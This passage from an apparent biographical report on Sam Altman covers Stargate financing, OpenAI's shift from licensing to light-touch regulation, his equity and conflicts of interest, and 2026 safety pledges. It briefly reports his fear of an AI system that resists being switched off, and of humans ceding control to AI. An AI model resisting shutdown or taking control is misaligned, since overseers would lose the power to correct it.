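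Within hours of the announcement, Musk wrote on X that the partners "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was wrong and invited him to visit the first site. Musk, who ran a competing AI company, had reason to disparage the project. He was right that the partners did not have $500 billion, but developers of large infrastructure normally borrow as they build, and lenders often finance a data centre once a customer has signed a long lease. Stargate's real weakness was that its main customer, OpenAI, depended on revenue it did not yet have to pay for the project's capacity.

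The US government put no money into the venture. Trump offered to use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity, and his administration could also speed up permits and approve chip exports. Altman told Trump at the announcement that they could not have done it without him, though work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024 under Biden. The government's help mattered more abroad. Altman went with Trump to the Gulf in May 2025, and the partners announced a five-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates. The first gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, was expected to go to OpenAI. The campus needed American permission to import Nvidia's most advanced chips.

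The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2025 that SoftBank and OpenAI had disagreed over sites in the United States and had cut their near-term goal to one small data centre by the end of the year. OpenAI went ahead by signing contracts directly with Oracle, which would build or lease the data centres and charge OpenAI for computing power. One contract was reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years, when OpenAI's revenue was around $13 billion a year. OpenAI called these projects Stargate too, so the name came to cover most of its data-centre plans and not just the original joint venture.

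In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more American sites, which they said brought Stargate to nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Much less was running at the time. The first buildings at Abilene had opened, and the whole site was designed for about 1.2 of the ten gigawatts the partners wanted. In July 2026 the Revolving Door Project still described the venture as "hobbled by funding challenges" and treated completing even a fraction of it as uncertain.

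### From licensing to a "light touch"

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the new administration's planned AI strategy. The company proposed a voluntary partnership in which developers would work with the federal government to test models for national-security risks. In return, developers would get preemption, meaning that federal policy would override state laws on the security of the most advanced models. OpenAI also asked for the right to train models on copyrighted material and for more government use of AI. It argued that state rules would burden American developers while Chinese developers ignored them, and that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

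The case for preemption is strongest where state laws conflict. If one state required a developer to publish the details of a safety test and another required it to keep them secret, no single product could comply with both. Even compatible laws mean paperwork and legal fees in fifty states, which a start-up can afford less easily than OpenAI can. But the effect of preemption on safety depends on the federal rule that replaces the state ones. If that rule is voluntary, a company could decline to take part, and the states could no longer require anything of it. OpenAI had opposed California's safety bill in favour of federal rules. Seven months later, it was asking the federal government to set aside the states' rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation.

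Altman testified on 8 May 2025 to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz, alongside Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave. Altman said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Two years earlier, he had asked the Senate to require such approval through a licensing agency. At the 2025 hearing, he also said he could not imagine how OpenAI would comply with fifty sets of state rules, and asked for one federal framework with a "light touch".

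In 2023 Altman wanted licences only for future, more capable models, so he could oppose mandatory approval for the models of 2025 without contradicting himself. But those models were approaching one of the thresholds he had suggested, the ability to help create biological agents. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. If Altman still wanted licensing for dangerous models, the hearing was an obvious time to say so.

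Congress came close to blocking state AI laws without replacing them with a federal rule. Republicans added a moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's budget bill, and Cruz championed it in the Senate. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Altman gave to four Republicans that year, including Tillis, who cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, and Guthrie, who had backed it in the House. That December Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "burdensome" state laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the agencies would have to persuade a court or use powers that Congress had already given them.

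Meanwhile, OpenAI became more willing to accept state laws that resembled one another. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI did not endorse the bill but said it was happy with the outcome. New York passed a similar law in December, and OpenAI publicly took credit for aligning it with California's, according to the Revolving Door Project. A few matching state laws still bind a company, but they give it much of the consistency it would get from federal preemption.

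Federal policy moved further from Altman's 2023 proposal. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI had supported the order and worked on it with the White House. Participation was voluntary and, as Gizmodo reports, the order specified that nothing in it authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

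### Risk in 2025, and why his position changed

A month after the hearing, Altman published the essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote, but he thought the change would feel manageable to people living through it. He expected AI systems that could produce new insights to arrive in 2026, and robots that could do useful physical work in 2027. In 2015 he had worried that progress might suddenly go vertical. He now argued that a steep curve looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, and that people adapt as they go.

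Altman wrote in the essay that developers first had to solve the alignment problem, which he defined as reliably getting AI to act on what people collectively want over the long term. Then they should make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controlled too much of it. His example of misaligned AI was the social-media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their own longer-term wishes. This is a much milder failure than extinction, which he had warned of in 2015 but did not mention in the essay. He did not explain how anyone would know that the alignment problem had been solved, or who could stop a company that made superintelligence widely available before then.

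Altman still worried about catastrophe, and at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 he described three frightening possibilities. Someone might use superintelligence for an attack, for example with a biological weapon, before others could defend themselves. People might lose control of an AI system that resisted being switched off. Or society might come to rely on AI so heavily that AI was in effect in charge, even though no system had tried to take over. A licence based on safety tests would help most with the first two, because a regulator can test whether a model has dangerous knowledge or resists shutdown, but not how much a society will come to depend on it.

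This makes it hard to attribute his turn on regulation to better evidence about safety. Hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT without a catastrophe, and Altman could reasonably have become more confident in releasing models gradually and correcting problems as they appeared. But that record was little evidence about the safety of the more capable models he had wanted licensed, and OpenAI's findings on biology were a reason for more concern.

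Competition with China is a better explanation for Altman's shift toward lighter regulation, but an incomplete one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model and that anyone could download. A long approval process would have hurt American companies more once their lead was down to months. But Altman had raised the same worry about China in 2023 and still asked for a regulatory agency. Competition with China also doesn't explain much of the objection to state laws that only require a company to publish its safety plans, since these need not delay a release.

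OpenAI's commercial interest had changed more. Licensing would not have applied to any of its products in 2023, but by 2025 it might have delayed the next ones. The company was also committing to data centres that only rapid growth could pay for, which made delays more expensive. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day, and OpenAI needed his help with electricity and chip exports, so it had little to gain by asking him for a licensing agency. But OpenAI had opposed California's bill before Trump won. Commercial interest therefore probably explains why the shift against regulation began, and Trump's victory explains how openly Altman then spoke against rules he had once proposed.

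Altman has since defended lighter rules on principle. He told Politico in October 2026 that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. He made an exception for the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. He supported testing and limits for the most advanced models but opposed licences for those a generation or two behind. By then he had also backed a call to slow AI development.

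## The equity question, the court disclosures and the call to slow AI, October 2025 to December 2026

The slowdown that Altman backed in September 2026 would have cost him less than it would have cost many of his colleagues, because he owned no OpenAI shares in his own name. His money was in other companies, several of which did business with OpenAI. In May 2026 he faced questions about those dealings in court, from Congress and from ten state attorneys general.

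### Why he has no OpenAI shares

Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. He held no shares directly, but he didn't mention a small indirect stake he had through two venture funds, which was probably trivial to him. An OpenAI spokesperson later said that the stake was well under 1% and that he had sold it, according to Burleigh (2025), in *OpenAI may soon be the most valuable private company*. In October 2026 he told Vanity Fair that he still had a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment, as Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*. Both statements can be true. Altman said in a December 2024 podcast interview that he had sold the part he held through a Sequoia fund and kept the part he held through a Y Combinator fund.

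He was also the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, although OpenAI said he had no financial interest in it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him in 2023, later said he had never told the board that he owned the fund. OpenAI moved control of it to another partner in March 2024.

That September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering giving Altman 7% of the company as part of a plan to become a more conventional business. At the $150 billion valuation then under discussion, the shares would have been worth about $10.5 billion, several times his fortune. Altman told staff there was no plan to give him a giant stake. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had discussed whether to give him shares but not specific figures.

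In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft received about 27%, and Altman received none. The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Greg Brockman owns slightly under 3%, which accounts for most of his $25.5 billion fortune, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026).

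OpenAI's board could still give Altman shares, as most companies do with their chief executives. At the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 1% grant would be worth $8.5 billion, and the 7% stake reported in 2024 would be worth about $60 billion. No such grant had become public by early December 2026.

Altman told Vanity Fair that turning down shares had been a mistake and that having none was "weirdly, this big trust-destroying thing". He said most people do not think about the world that way. He said he wished he had just taken the stock, though there was nothing more he wanted to buy. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world.

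Altman's lack of shares in OpenAI also worsens his conflicts of interest. A chief executive with a large stake in his company loses money when it overpays a supplier. Altman owns about 30% of the fusion company Helion. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, his share of the gain would be about $30 million, and he would lose almost nothing as an investor in OpenAI. If he owned 7% of OpenAI, he would lose about $7 million, which would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

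### What the court exhibit showed

Elon Musk had sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, seeking $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had taken his donations for a nonprofit and then enriched themselves by turning it into a business. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported the change and wanted control for himself.

On 12 May 2026 Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court in Oakland a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, with the value of his stakes at the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that the largest were $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, a total of about $2.6 billion. Most of the other stakes, including those in the chipmaker Cerebras, the device maker Humane and the drug company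 Formation Bio, were far smaller or had no reported value.

The exhibit also showed that Altman had sold his Reddit stake by the end of 2025, which conflicts with reports that he is still a major shareholder. Those reports seem to rely on old figures. Reddit's 2024 prospectus, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), listed him as its third-largest shareholder, as Robison (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners*. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) counted 12.2 million shares, then worth $1.4 billion.

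Investors who own more than 5% of a listed company's shares generally have to report their stake to the SEC. Blarkad's *Reddit, Inc*, a page that compiles these reports, lists filings from February to May 2026, and none names Altman. This is weak evidence of a sale, because an investor below 5% doesn't have to file, and one whose stake hasn't changed doesn't have to file again. The exhibit is much better evidence, so Altman has most likely sold his stake, though he could still have a small interest through someone else's fund.

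### One stake, two very different values

Altman's Helion stake shows how much his fortune depends on the valuation used. Helion (2025) said it raised $425 million in January 2025 at a post-money valuation of $5.425 billion, which is the price of a new share multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. The more exact court figure for Altman's stake, $1.65 billion, is about 30% of that valuation. He agreed in court that he owned roughly a third.

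In June 2026 Helion (2026) announced that it had raised another $465 million at a post-money valuation of $15.5 billion, which gave the new investors 3% of the company. Helion did not name Altman among the investors. If he did not take part, his share would have fallen from about 30.4% to 29.5%, worth about $4.6 billion at the new price.

But Forbes put his entire fortune at only $3.3 billion that September, according to Forbes Türkiye's *Forbes 400’ün en zengin yeni üyesi* (2026). The cutoff for the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans was $4.4 billion, so at the June price Altman's Helion stake alone would have qualified him.

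Forbes had most likely not updated the value of the stake. In August, Fore reported that Forbes listed it at $1.65 billion, the same as the court figure for the end of 2025. If the rest of the Forbes estimate is right, replacing that figure with $4.6 billion gives Altman a fortune of about $6.2 billion.

That would still be a paper value. The June investors bought only 3% of Helion, and Altman could hardly sell ten times as much at the same price. New investors in private companies also usually get better terms than older shareholders, such as the right to be repaid first if the company fails. Helion had no revenue as of May. The $6.2 billion figure better reflects the latest funding round, but Altman could probably raise much less in cash.

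### Deals and recusals

Molo argued that Altman had used OpenAI to increase the value of his own investments. Altman replied that he had recused himself from decisions in which he had a personal interest. How much this protected OpenAI depends on when he recused himself.

Altman recused himself from OpenAI's deal with Helion only after recommending it. He was chairman of Helion in late 2022 when, according to his testimony, he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with the company and vouched for it as a good deal. The companies signed an agreement on future energy supplies in 2024, and Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. When Molo asked what the recusal had covered, he said "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. The people who completed the deal knew that their chief executive wanted it.

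Altman also testified that OpenAI had never bought or received any power from Helion. He knew of a second agreement, in March 2026, but not its details. He left Helion's board that month as the companies explored working together "at significant scale" (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). Leaving the board ended one of his two conflicting roles but did not change his shareholding.

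A more serious allegation appears in a letter the House Oversight Committee (2026) sent Altman on 8 May. It cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that he had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. That valuation was more than six times Helion's previous one and would have made his own stake worth over $10 billion on paper. Some employees reportedly avoided an internal chat channel about the proposal for fear their messages might end up in court. In June, outside investors valued Helion at less than half of the proposed figure, which suggests that OpenAI would have paid far too much. Helion did not name OpenAI among those investors.

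Altman took part in negotiating OpenAI's deal with Reddit. OpenAI agreed in May 2024 to pay for Reddit's content, in a deal that GeekWire put at $200 million. *Sam Altman, leader of OpenAI and one of Reddit’s largest investors* (Counts, 2024) pointed out his overlapping roles at the time. If he or his funds already held the 12.2 million shares counted that October, each $1 rise in Reddit's share price increased their value by $12.2 million. Altman said that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. Other people were in the room, and the board approved the final terms. He called this a "standard corporate recusal", but a person who negotiates a deal has not recused himself in the ordinary sense. Board approval is a separate safeguard, and its value depends on how well the directors could judge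 the price without relying on him.

The Cerebras charge is much weaker. OpenAI had agreed to a $10 billion computing deal with the chipmaker, but Altman's stake in the company was worth only $3.2 million. Even if the deal had doubled Cerebras's value, his gain would have equalled about 0.1 per cent of his fortune.

The jury rejected Musk's suit because he had filed it too late, 虎嗅网 reports. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether Altman's recusals were good enough.

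The House committee had asked for a briefing and for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies from 2015 onward, both by 22 May. It was particularly interested in an audit committee that OpenAI's board created to review such conflicts after Altman returned in 2023. The House committee also noted that Brockman, OpenAI's president, owned part of Altman's family fund and had stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed, so the two men shared some financial interests.

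On 12 May, ten Republican attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, wrote to ask the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely when the company went public. They said state pension funds would probably become "forced buyers" through index funds, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). The SEC declined to comment, and neither it nor the committee is known to have reached any finding. OpenAI has since postponed its listing, which also delays the prospectus. US rules would require the prospectus to disclose significant deals involving its executives' own investments.

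### Shares for the public and tests before release

In early July 2026, several outlets reported that Altman had suggested giving 5% of OpenAI to a US sovereign wealth fund, which the government would own. The reported offer did not commit OpenAI to anything. Torres (2026), in *OpenAI Offers US Government a 5% Equity Stake*, used an old valuation of OpenAI to value the stake at about $15 billion. At a valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $43 billion. Altman said a week later that the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies".

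The idea resembles the American Equity Fund he proposed in 2021 but is much smaller, since a single gift of 5% equals two years of that plan's tax on one company. OpenAI's existing shareholders would bear the cost, so Altman would give up almost nothing. The government would also have a financial reason to regulate OpenAI leniently.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI went through something close to the government approval that Altman had opposed in the Senate a year earlier. Under pressure from the Trump administration, the company at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners. It made "many changes" during talks with officials, then released the models widely in July after what it called a green light from the government (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Altman said such testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair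 and quick".

No law required OpenAI to wait. But the administration had just used export controls to force Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, so OpenAI could hardly ignore the government's concerns. The process gave officials some of the power Altman had proposed in 2023 for a licensing agency, but without the legal framework.

### The call to slow down

On 2 September 2026, Altman called on countries to adopt AI. The call imposed no obligation on OpenAI, which stood to gain customers. Ten days later, he agreed with a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development and let outside evaluators work inside AI companies. These positions are compatible because countries can make more use of existing models while developers take longer over the next ones. But there is a commercial tension between them, since wider use brings in money for training more powerful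 models.

Altman had opposed a six-month pause in 2023, though he had also suggested a yearly limit on progress. OpenAI could let evaluators in on its own. Slowing down is harder, because a company that slows down alone risks losing its lead to competitors. Altman's support for slowing down did not by itself oblige OpenAI to delay any training or release. For that, the company would need to accept a limit that outsiders could check.

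On 12 September, Altman did announce one delay, saying OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had work to do on safety and on how the industry and governments could cooperate (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). In July he had said he did not know whether it would list that year. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that he called it an "ill-advised moment to go public".

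Staying private spares OpenAI the pressure of quarterly results, which could make it easier to hold back a model. But the delay involved little financial sacrifice. Investors were already discussing a private funding round that could value the company at $1.2 trillion, according to 虎嗅网. Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could, and that after listing it would put its mission first even if its share price fell a lot. Whether it keeps that promise will depend largely on the foundation, which controls the company and is one of its largest shareholders.

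On 29 September OpenAI joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Fortune described as a voluntary safety pact. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. On 3 December the White House said that OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could be in place a month before the standards. The accord commits OpenAI to more than Altman's statements do, because it sets specific tasks and dates. But a company that missed them would break a public promise, not a law, and none of the tasks requires it to slow down.

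In late November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Altman said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, so he and Altman may not disagree much on the principle. Altman's remarks set no rule for OpenAI, which would still have to specify which decisions its systems may not make. The widespread adoption he had urged on countries in September could also lead, without anyone choosing it, to the over-reliance on AI he had warned about in 2025.
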